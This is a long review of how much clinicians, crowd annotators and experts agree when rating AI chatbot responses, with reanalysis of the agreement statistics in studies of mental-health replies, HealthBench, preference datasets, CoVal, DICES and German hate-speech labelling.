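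Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three outlooks, which they call safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and accepted safe responses that did little else for the user. Rater B looked for empathy and practical next steps, because someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and not seek help again. Rater C stressed that advice suited to one cultural community may be wrong for another, and that a chatbot knows little about a user's circumstances. The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different principles, and doubt that more calibration would have reduced the disagreement.

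The main example is the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a response explains the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), while Rater A used only 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4. C reserved high scores for responses that reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them, whereas A only expected a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

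The rubric probably widened this gap. A score of 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a referral where warranted. A score of 2 was for a response that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. No score covered a response that referred the user to a professional and did not overstep, but left out the disclaimer. Expert A appears to have scored such responses on the referral, and Expert C on the missing disclaimer. Adding a level for these responses might have brought their scores closer, but the two would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot must always say what it is.

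The rubric also conflicts with Jafari and colleagues' view that C's high scores on the two harm factors mean C saw more danger in the responses. That view would fit C's strictness elsewhere, but a 5 on severity means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the responses safer than the other two raters did. Unless C misread the scale, C found the responses harmless but inadequate.

### Severity and order

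One rater can be much harsher than another and still agree about which responses are better. If one psychiatrist gives four responses 3, 4, 4 and 5, and a stricter colleague gives them 1, 2, 2 and 3, they rank the responses identically. But ICC(2,1) is only 0.25, and alpha, treating the scores as numbers, is −0.17.

ICC(2,1) is low in the example because its total variance includes the difference in severity between raters. Another version, often called the consistency ICC, leaves that difference out and equals 1. For this reason, *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which compares AI judges with clinicians, reports order, scale and leniency separately.

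The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much differences in severity affect the psychiatrists' agreement. On boundaries, the variance between the three average scores is about 0.82. A's scores had a variance of about 0.49, and C's about 0.20. If B's varied as much as A's, the average is 0.39 and the total variance is about 1.21. The published ICC of 0.087 means that 8.7% of this total, or about 0.105, is variance between responses. Dividing 0.105 by 0.39, which leaves out severity, gives a consistency ICC of about 0.27. This is three times the published figure but still poor. On active listening, the variance between the average scores is only 0.04, so removing severity would barely change the ICC of 0.295. Severity therefore accounts for much of the low ICC on boundaries, the worst result, but not for the generally low reliability.

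Constant severity cancels out in a preference pair because the same person judges both responses, so the stricter colleague in the example would always pick the same winner as the lenient one. We can't tell whether C would, because C's boundary scores were 2 for both responses in about 85% of all possible pairs. C's choice between two such responses might match A's or might rest on something else, so we can't convert the ICCs into an agreement rate for preference data.

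Jafari and colleagues do not report a rank correlation between raters or a consistency ICC. Their Friedman test, which compares several raters of the same items, found that the three psychiatrists scored at different levels. A scored above C in 52% of comparisons and below C in 15%, while B scored above C in 37% and below C in 31%. Because these figures pool all eight factors, and C was more lenient than B on harm but harsher on boundaries and empathy, the nearly even split between B and C does not show that they ordered the responses differently. The study's released dataset has four responses to each of 90 prompts, which gives 540 pairs. A direct test would check how often two psychiatrists gave the higher score to the same response in a pair.

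### Whether suicide divides psychiatrists most

Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement among the psychiatrists by mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the three scores from their mean. It was 0.602 for responses about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.564 for delusions, and was lowest for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.461. They write in their summary that responses about suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other category, although the deviation for hallucinations was slightly higher than for suicidal thoughts.

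These differences are small. All ten category averages lie between 0.44, the deviation for scores of 4, 4 and 3, and 0.67, the deviation for scores of 5, 4 and 3. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD has a p-value of 0.022, but ten categories form 45 pairs, and about one pair would be expected to have a p-value that low even if the categories did not differ. The most disputed responses support the researchers better, as seven of the top ten concerned suicide or self-harm.

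The researchers describe the study as an existence proof and call for replication with other panels. They acknowledge that they had only three raters, all trained in the United States, and that their new rubric needs further validation. The psychiatrists also rated isolated replies instead of whole conversations, and rated each reply only once.

### Narrower questions about the same risks

In other studies, clinicians have agreed far more closely when judging how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation of the open-source safety test VERA-MH, clinicians rated chatbots' behaviour as best practice, suboptimal, or high potential for harm, with an inter-rater reliability of about 0.77. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) used a checklist with items such as whether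 the model named the danger in the user's message. In its reanalysis of earlier ratings, chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.64 for naming the danger to 0.82 for pointing to a specific resource.

Raters in both studies answered narrower questions than those in Jafari and colleagues' study. Two raters can agree on whether a response mentions a crisis line but disagree on how warm it should be. The sample of responses may matter too, since raters agree more easily when some responses are plainly bad.

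The same experts can also agree more on some qualities than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained raters scored emotional-support replies on three qualities. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.80 for Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse. The confidence interval for Endorse runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so agreement on that quality could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

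### OpenAI's clinicians and guidelines

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the largest panel, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners who helped change how ChatGPT responds to psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal responses to difficult prompts, and others analysed model responses, rated their safety or advised on the general approach.

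Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new GPT-5 model and earlier models. They agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable or undesirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability but gives no figure corrected for chance agreement.

To train its models on clinical judgement, OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. Each describes a type of sensitive conversation and how the model should and should not behave in it. Outside experts review the definitions and policies, and OpenAI then trains the model to follow them. In automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the new GPT-5 scored 92% for compliance with the taxonomies, against 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who reviewed such conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older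 GPT-4o.

A guide has to give one answer even where clinicians disagree. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says he likes talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks him warmly but tells him it is there to add to what people give him, not replace them. One clinician might think the reminder protects a lonely user, and another that it will drive him away. OpenAI does not explain how it settled such disputes. If OpenAI checked an annotator against the finished guide, it would be measuring agreement with its own standard, which clinicians had informed, rather than agreement with the clinicians.

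### How 74% agreement can mean an ICC of 0.19

The same ratings could produce a percentage agreement as high as OpenAI's and an ICC as low as the psychiatrists'. Suppose two clinicians each call 80 out of 100 responses desirable. They agree that 67 are desirable and 7 are undesirable, and they split on the other 26. Their raw agreement is 74%, in the middle of OpenAI's range. Chance agreement is 68%, so kappa is only about 0.19. The ICC is nearly equal to kappa when there are two labels and both raters use them in the same proportions, and 0.19 is well inside the range Jafari and colleagues found.

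If each clinician had instead called half of the responses undesirable, the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. OpenAI selected conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, which may have kept the labels fairly balanced, but it does not publish the proportions.

Reducing a five-point scale to two labels also changes what counts as disagreement. If one psychiatrist rates a response 3 and another rates it 5, they disagree on the full scale, but they agree if 3 or higher counts as acceptable. On correctness, where all three averages were between 3.78 and 4.28, that cutoff would probably hide much of the disagreement. On boundaries, it would give A and C different labels for at least 92% of the responses.

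In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (Rahman, Badawi and colleagues, 2026), three licensed clinicians rated 267 AI-written therapeutic responses from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. The researchers grouped ratings of 1 and 2 as inadequate and 3 to 5 as adequate. On average, all three clinicians' ratings fell in the same group 96% of the time, ranging from 91.6% for guidance to 98.8% for safety.

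Nearly all of the responses were good, because the researchers' system had revised them repeatedly before the clinicians saw them. One clinician's average scores for them ranged from 4.17 on guidance to 4.98 on safety. When clinicians mark very few responses as inadequate, they agree on almost all of them, even if they never flag the same one. If each of three clinicians marked a random 1.4% of responses as inadequate, all three would still agree on about 96%. Rahman and colleagues do not report how many ratings were inadequate, so we cannot correct their agreement figure for chance. They also report that at least two of the three clinicians agreed on every response, but this is always true when three people choose between two labels.

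### Physicians and missing information

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions, offers a much larger sample of expert judgements. Physicians read a conversation and a model's response, then mark whether the response meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of conversation, response and criterion, and 94% of the cases have exactly two judgements.

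The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, so their raw agreement was 77.5%. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, which would produce about 65% agreement by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.36. HealthBench reports lower agreement between physicians (55% to 75%, according to Borgohain and Mariathas), probably because it uses a measure that gives the rarer label equal weight.

Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The contrast with the psychiatrists may come from the format, since a specific criterion leaves raters less room to be harsh or lenient overall.

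The criterion accounted for another 15.8% of the variance, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as disagreement about particular cases, but their model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences that both physicians recognized between responses. A disagreement rate of 22.5% corresponds to only about 62% of the total variance, so roughly a quarter of the 81.8% reflects agreement that one response met its criterion and another did not.

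Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but on only 13.4% where medicine itself has no clear answer, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. Physicians had tagged the prompts for these kinds of uncertainty in a separate process. They can apparently agree on how a response should handle an open medical question, but judge differently when they have to guess at the patient's situation.

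Psychiatrist B also had to imagine who would receive each response, and suspected that the other raters imagined someone else. Two clinicians with identical values could disagree for that reason alone. Giving them a longer conversation to rate would help, but having them discuss principles would not. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so missing information is far from a complete explanation.

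### Experts who disagree with themselves

Neither the psychiatrists nor the HealthBench physicians judged any response twice, so some of their disagreement may come from inconsistency in each expert's own judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had classified as atypia, a borderline abnormality, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

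Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, found something similar outside medicine. Nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry, scored AI-written business proposals on six dimensions, such as technical validity and innovativeness. When experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. Lin and colleagues do not say how many scores they compared, and as few as eight would give these percentages.

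The main experiment trained a language model to imitate each expert. Before this training, the model's scores exactly matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time, which suggests that the experts scored very differently. The paper does not directly report how often the experts agreed with one another. Adding the experts' written criteria to the information used to adapt the model lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine experts.

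Lin and colleagues suggest that people may have reconstructed their reasons, because they wrote down their criteria after scoring. The psychiatrists also explained their ratings after finishing them. Their interviews are good evidence that they hold different views about what a chatbot should do, but weaker evidence that those views produced each score.

### How to read a crowd-expert rate

Expert disagreement limits how often even a perfect annotator could agree with an expert. If two equally accurate clinicians agree on 74% of responses and disagree only because of independent errors, an annotator who made no mistakes would agree with each of them on about 85%.

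When experts differ in their values, an annotator can look better than the experts. If 70% of psychiatrists prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, two psychiatrists chosen at random agree 58% of the time. An annotator who always shares the majority's view agrees with a random psychiatrist 70% of the time. The annotator scores higher without knowing more, because they never hold the minority view.

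Annotators can agree more with an average of several experts than the experts agree with one another. In *What Users Cannot See*, two AI judges reached kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 on Endorse against the average of two experts, who had reached 0.40 with each other. The paper warns against concluding that the AI judges did better than the people, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation. The same warning applies to crowd annotators.

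Where experts hold different standards, the result also depends on which experts the researchers hire. An annotator who considered a referral sufficient and gave a 4 to the 170 responses that psychiatrist A scored 4 would match A on all of them, but would match C on at most seven.

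## Which questions divide annotators

Most disagreements between annotators in general preference data involve matters such as length and layout, because most requests have little to do with contested values. Disagreement seems more likely when a request does involve contested values, as in politics, religion or sex, but few studies have measured how much more likely.

### Ten causes of diverging preferences

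In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement and combined the remaining scores. Zhang and colleagues restored those pairs and published the individual labels, with help from the dataset's creators.

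A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Pairs with significant preferences on both sides were more common in HelpSteer2 (15%) than in MultiPref (11%).

These rates are higher than they would be with two annotators, because each extra annotator adds another chance for a split. If each annotator has a 90% chance of preferring the same response, two annotators will split on 18% of pairs and four will split on 34%.

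The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so even experienced readers often differed about why annotators had disagreed.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
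| Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself as a server and the other imitates one | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
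| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Rejecting or answering a request for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Calling a garbled sum impossible or guessing what it means | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Reframing or correcting a question about why Latinos are "privileged" | 20% | 0% |
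| Errors | Offering a method for finding prime numbers in answer to a different problem | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so each column adds up to about 160%. The percentages come from at most 100 pairs per dataset, so a figure of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points. Chance could easily explain the difference between 38% and 44% for verbosity, but not the difference between 20% and 0% for ways of refusing.

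Length, layout and unclear requests were common causes of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error, although errors played a part in up to a quarter of cases. Disputes about safety and about how to refuse appeared only in MultiPref. These two causes and disputes about whether to refuse at all affected between 20% of diverging pairs in MultiPref, if the three always occurred together, and 41%, if they never did.

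### Common causes and divisive topics

These percentages do not show how likely annotators are to disagree about a value-laden prompt. They start with pairs that divided annotators and count the causes, whereas the claim about contested values starts with a kind of prompt and asks how often it divides people. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(V given D) = P(D given V) × P(V) / P(D)

Suppose that 5% of pairs concern contested values, and that annotators diverge on 80% of those pairs but on only 37% of the rest. Annotators would then diverge on about 39% of all pairs, as they do in MultiPref. Pairs about contested values would make up only 10% of the diverging pairs, even though they are more than twice as likely as other pairs to divide annotators.

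HelpSteer2's prompts may have included few requests that a model would refuse on safety grounds, so its zeros do not mean that its annotators agreed about safety. A direct test needs enough value-laden prompts to measure disagreement on them separately.

### OpenAI's comparison of public views with its policy

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of prompts for which the best answer could be a matter of opinion. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each. OpenAI produced three of the answers to represent different realistic opinions and the fourth with GPT-4o.

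The researchers then compared the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. They gave the document to a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, which ranked the same four answers. Participants never read the document. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. If 80% is the share of answer pairs ranked the same way, chance agreement is 50% and the chance-corrected figure is 0.60.

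Participants mostly agreed with the ranker on prompts about honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This only partly fits the claim about contested values, because fairness and objectivity are contested too.

The study also measured how often participants agreed with a policy, not how often they agreed with one another. If participants agree with the ranker on 60% of comparisons about sexual content, they may be split 60 to 40 on every comparison, or they may all agree with one another and want something different from the policy on 40% of comparisons. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them for later research.

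The Model Spec Ranker is an imperfect substitute for the people who wrote the policy. OpenAI had already trained the underlying model on data related to human preferences, so the ranker may have agreed with participants because of that training, even where the Model Spec implied a different ranking. That would make the policy look closer to public opinion than it is. Many of the Model Spec's rules are also open to interpretation. One is that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and OpenAI acknowledges that different readings of this rule would produce different rankings. A gap between the ranker and participants may therefore come from the ranker's reading of a rule rather than from the rule's intended meaning. OpenAI's staff could explain that meaning during internal review, but not for the hundreds of thousands of rankings that the study required.

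### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI used the largest gaps to propose changes to the Model Spec. In one method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a model checked against participants' explanations. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

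Some proposals clarified wording that allowed another reading, where participants agreed with the document's intent, while others changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. It was less willing to change rules with higher authority in the document, especially those that apply across its whole platform.

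The internal reviewers also considered risks that participants could not see from a single answer. They asked whether looser rules could enable mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. Participants had judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the model, and political content without weighing targeted persuasion at scale. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they supported the final proposals, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds after considering these risks.

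### Conflicting criteria in CoVal

Rankings alone do not show why people differ. The same participants also recorded what they wanted from an answer, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published these criteria. For each prompt, participants first ranked the answers and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria, which only they rated.

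After cleaning, the full dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. On average, each prompt had about 15 criteria and 17 participants. A second version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are meant to be compatible with one another.

One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria includes these four, all with a positive average rating:

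- Limit the answer to economic advantages, without moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it.
- Include Islamic context to explain why people practise and accept polygyny there.
- Assess how polygyny affects gender equality, including possible benefits and harms for women.
- Point out patriarchal power dynamics and potential drawbacks for women.

An answer that follows the first criterion exactly cannot follow the other three. A model could mention Islam as background without commenting on whether the practice is right, but some participants would probably still consider this a religious digression. Participants mainly disagree about what the user needs. One side trusts that the user needs what they asked for, while the other thinks that describing the advantages without the disadvantages for women would be misleading.

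The core version requires a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality. It omits both criteria about religion, but includes gender equality even though some participants wanted economic advantages alone. Someone who saw only the core version would not know that participants had disagreed about this.

Some disputes remain even in the core version. In another prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Its four core criteria include a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions, and an affirmation that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would not consider the affirmation neutral. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

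The criteria predict a group's ranking better than an individual's. In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, but the scores matched the group's combined order in about 75%. Averaging rankings removes individual differences, as majority voting does for labels. The test was also hard, because all three answers to each prompt were versions of the same answer. The criteria can reveal a dispute, but they explain only a modest part of each person's choices.

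### Topics in German TikTok comments

Hakimi and colleagues report agreement by topic in their German hate-speech data. The data allow a direct comparison of topics, although they are not preference pairs. The table shows the raw agreement between pairs of annotators for six of the 22 topics.

| Topic | Comments | Pairwise agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal violence | 16 | 56.0% | 0.08 |
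| Border control | 13 | 60.8% | 0.06 |
| Refugees and asylum | 20 | 65.0% | 0.25 |
| Islam | 10 | 68.5% | 0.15 |
| Rejection rhetoric | 12 | 91.7% | −0.03 |
| Support for the AfD | 108 | 95.1% | 0.50 |

Annotators agreed far less on comments about criminal violence, borders, asylum and Islam than on slogans supporting the AfD, a German party that opposes immigration. The samples for the contested topics are very small, so the exact ranking of those topics by agreement means little.

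Raw agreement on the clear topics is high partly because annotators gave most comments the same label. No annotator marked more than 8% of the AfD comments as hostile to immigrants, for example. After correcting for chance, agreement is still much lower on criminal violence (alpha = 0.08) than on support for the AfD (alpha = 0.50). On rejection rhetoric, agreement was no better than chance.

Annotators sometimes agree on politically charged topics. Comments about people from Afghanistan, Syria and Turkey had a pairwise agreement of 87.3% and an alpha of 0.73, the highest in the dataset. Annotators may find it easier to recognise an attack on a named nationality than to decide whether a demand for stricter borders is also an attack on immigrants.

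One annotator marked 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile, about 40 points above the average of the other five. The gap was 28 points on Ukraine and Ukrainians, but there was hardly any gap on support for the AfD. This pattern suggests a particular view of which economic complaints count as hostility to immigrants. Carelessness or equal strictness about everything would not have produced it. Hakimi and colleagues did not select annotators by political orientation, so they could not test whether the annotator's politics explained the pattern.

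### Safety ratings and demographic groups

The *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to record such differences in judgements about chatbots. The researchers took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, and had 123 US raters of different ages and ethnicities judge every conversation on 16 safety questions. If a rater answered "yes" to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, political content or policy violations, that rater's overall rating of the conversation was unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

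Agreement differed between demographic groups, but their ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than other groups. When agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters scored highest and multiracial raters lowest. The rankings may differ because some labels were more common than others, since a group that labels nearly everything safe will score well on the second measure.

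High agreement within a group also doesn't show that its members differ from everyone else, since they may agree just as much with outsiders. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic categories as rough substitutes for social experience and acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere differences of belief from rater error or poor task design. Their quality checks may also have removed some sincere views, because one reason for excluding raters was that they gave every conversation the same label.

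Google's trust and safety experts labelled the same conversations. They were the developer's reference raters, since they also wrote the rating guidelines. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe on 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%.

Despite this imbalance, a large minority of the crowd may have shared the experts' concern about many conversations in the first group, but a majority label does not show this. If 40 of the 104 raters call a conversation unsafe and the other 64 call it safe, the majority label is "safe".

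### Prompts with several acceptable answers

Annotators can also prefer different answers without rejecting each other's choice. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 participants in Malaysia. They wrote 107 value-laden prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussions and generated three answers to each. Three participants judged each answer separately as acceptable or unacceptable, so each could accept all three answers or none.

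People may disagree about the date of Malaysia's independence, for instance. Some may give 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Each date is correct for a different event, so someone could accept both. If an annotator must choose one, the label doesn't show that the other was also acceptable.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had support from two or more participants. Chua and colleagues use the term "hidden consensus" for the supported answers that would be lost if only one winner were chosen, and they attribute this support to different cultural and historical perspectives.

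But the 79% could have arisen without any shared perspective. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted any given answer about 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two answers with majority support.

The method for choosing a winner also affects which answer comes out ahead. Answer A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, though each had majority support on 73 to 80 prompts. With only three participants, ties are common. If acceptance were random and every tie went to the earlier letter, A would win on about 56 prompts, B on 31 and C on 19. The apparent preference for A may therefore come largely from how the researchers broke ties.

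The participants' written explanations are better evidence, because some participants gave coherent local or practical reasons for accepting different answers. The study also shows that people often accept more than one answer.

### Why annotators divide

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why annotators disagree on contested questions. There may be no external fact that settles the question, the guidelines may be open to interpretation, or annotators may weigh shared values differently.

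The German data offer some support for the idea that annotators disagree more when no fact settles the question. Annotators agreed more on whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, which is largely a factual question, than on whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. In the main round, alpha was 0.59 for the first question and 0.43 for the second. In the pilot, all six annotators agreed that the comment "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" referred to immigrants, but split four to two on whether it was hostile.

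The lack of a settled answer does not by itself make annotators disagree. Physicians judging health answers disagreed hardly more on questions that medicine has not settled than on questions with no uncertainty. Annotators can also disagree when the facts are settled, because they may miss errors or differ on how much errors matter. This happened in up to a quarter of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues coded.

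The evidence about unclear instructions is more direct, because researchers changed the task and measured agreement again. Agreement rose sharply when Hakimi and colleagues split their single question about hostility into two. The written guidelines did not change, so they cannot explain the increase. Annotators answering the single question had been inconsistent about the line between criticising a policy and attacking a group, and the two questions made them consider the topic and the portrayal separately.

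The new annotators also had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers excluded one who passed the attention checks but rarely agreed with the others about negative portrayal. Removing a dissenter raises agreement even if that person labelled carefully, so the narrower questions may account for only part of the improvement. Much disagreement remained even with the two questions.

The CoVal criteria fit the idea that people share values but weigh them differently. In one prompt, a manager wants to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants' criteria for the answer included a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral, non-judgemental tone, and both had positive average ratings. A person can value both and still have to decide which matters more in this answer. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbot replies described a similar conflict between safety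 and warmth.

But a positive average does not show that the same people wanted both, since some participants may have cared only about the objection and others only about the tone. A better test would give each participant two answers that differ only in whether they object or stay neutral, and ask how much the participant values each quality. Participants in CoVal also rated the criteria after ranking the answers, so some may have chosen criteria to justify a ranking they had already made.

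The evidence is strongest for unclear instructions as a cause of disagreement, because changing the question changed the level of agreement. The other two explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from patterns in the labels and the reasons people gave for their choices.

### How many raters a divided question needs

Most datasets have too few labels per item to show how divided people are. If 70% of the annotator pool prefers one response and 30% prefers the other, three annotators will be unanimous 37% of the time. Ten annotators will be unanimous less than 3% of the time, but their estimate of the 70% share will still have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. With 100 annotators, the margin is about nine points.

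In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. They simulated ratings based on real datasets of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. In each simulation, model A drew its labels from the same distribution as the human raters, while model B's distribution was partly noise (30% in the main comparison). They then looked for the smallest number of labels a statistical test needed to reliably show that A was better.

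The result depended on the metric used to compare the models with people. One metric measured only whether a model matched the majority label. Another, total variation, compared the share of raters who chose each label, so a 60 to 40 split counted differently from a 90 to 10 split. The table gives the smallest successful budget and, in brackets, the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result within that budget.

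| Dataset | Majority label | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels (1 rater) | 1,000 labels (120 raters) |
| DICES, chatbot safety | 1,000 labels (1 rater) | 500 labels (80 raters) |
| D3code, offensive language | 2,500 labels (2 raters) | 1,000 labels (140 raters) |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 labels (1 rater) | 250 labels (40 raters) |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 labels (100 raters) | 250 labels (240 raters) |

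One or two raters per item usually worked best for matching the majority, and extra money was better spent on more items. The best number for matching the full range of opinion was always well above ten. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that capturing human disagreement often takes more than ten.

The original simulation treated every label as if it came from a new person, but in practice one strict rater affects every item they label. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) therefore resampled real raters together with their labels across items. For DICES, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on two measures that compare full distributions. For toxic comments, which the same people had labelled in batches of 20,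 keeping the batches together raised the budget for comparing majority labels from 500 to 2,500.

These studies are about comparing finished models, not training reward models, and none of their datasets consists of preference pairs. The first study also lacks a test on newly collected data. Its most efficient designs would be of little use for finding which topics divide people, because 500 labels at 80 raters per conversation cover only about six conversations.

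A study of which topics divide annotators needs many prompts per topic as well as many raters per prompt. Hakimi and colleagues collected 4,350 labels on the 1,200 comments that several people rated, but had only 10 to 20 comments on most of the topics with the lowest agreement. They had sampled comments by political party and likely label, not by topic. A study with 30 prompts chosen in advance on each of ten topics, and ten raters per prompt, would need 3,000 labels.

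## Errors annotators miss and opinions they do not hold

An agreement rate alone cannot distinguish mistakes from guesses or considered choices, but experiments on annotators can help. Some researchers checked annotators' judgements against known facts, and others compared the ratings that the same person gave to identical or similar items.

### Factual errors in confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether the tone of an answer affects how many errors people find in it. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers used hidden instructions to tell the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers from Prolific marked the errors in each answer. The researchers collected 7,200 annotations on 1,500 answers,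 and checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Tone of the answer | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Different values cannot explain this gap, because whether a claim is false does not depend on the annotator's values. The last column may overstate how well the crowd did, since it counts every error they reported as real.

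Annotators had instructions to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent less than three minutes on each pair, checking both answers for seven kinds of error. That is probably too little time to look up every claim.

A general impression of an answer can also affect how people judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators answers that a model had written for different requests. The annotators correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

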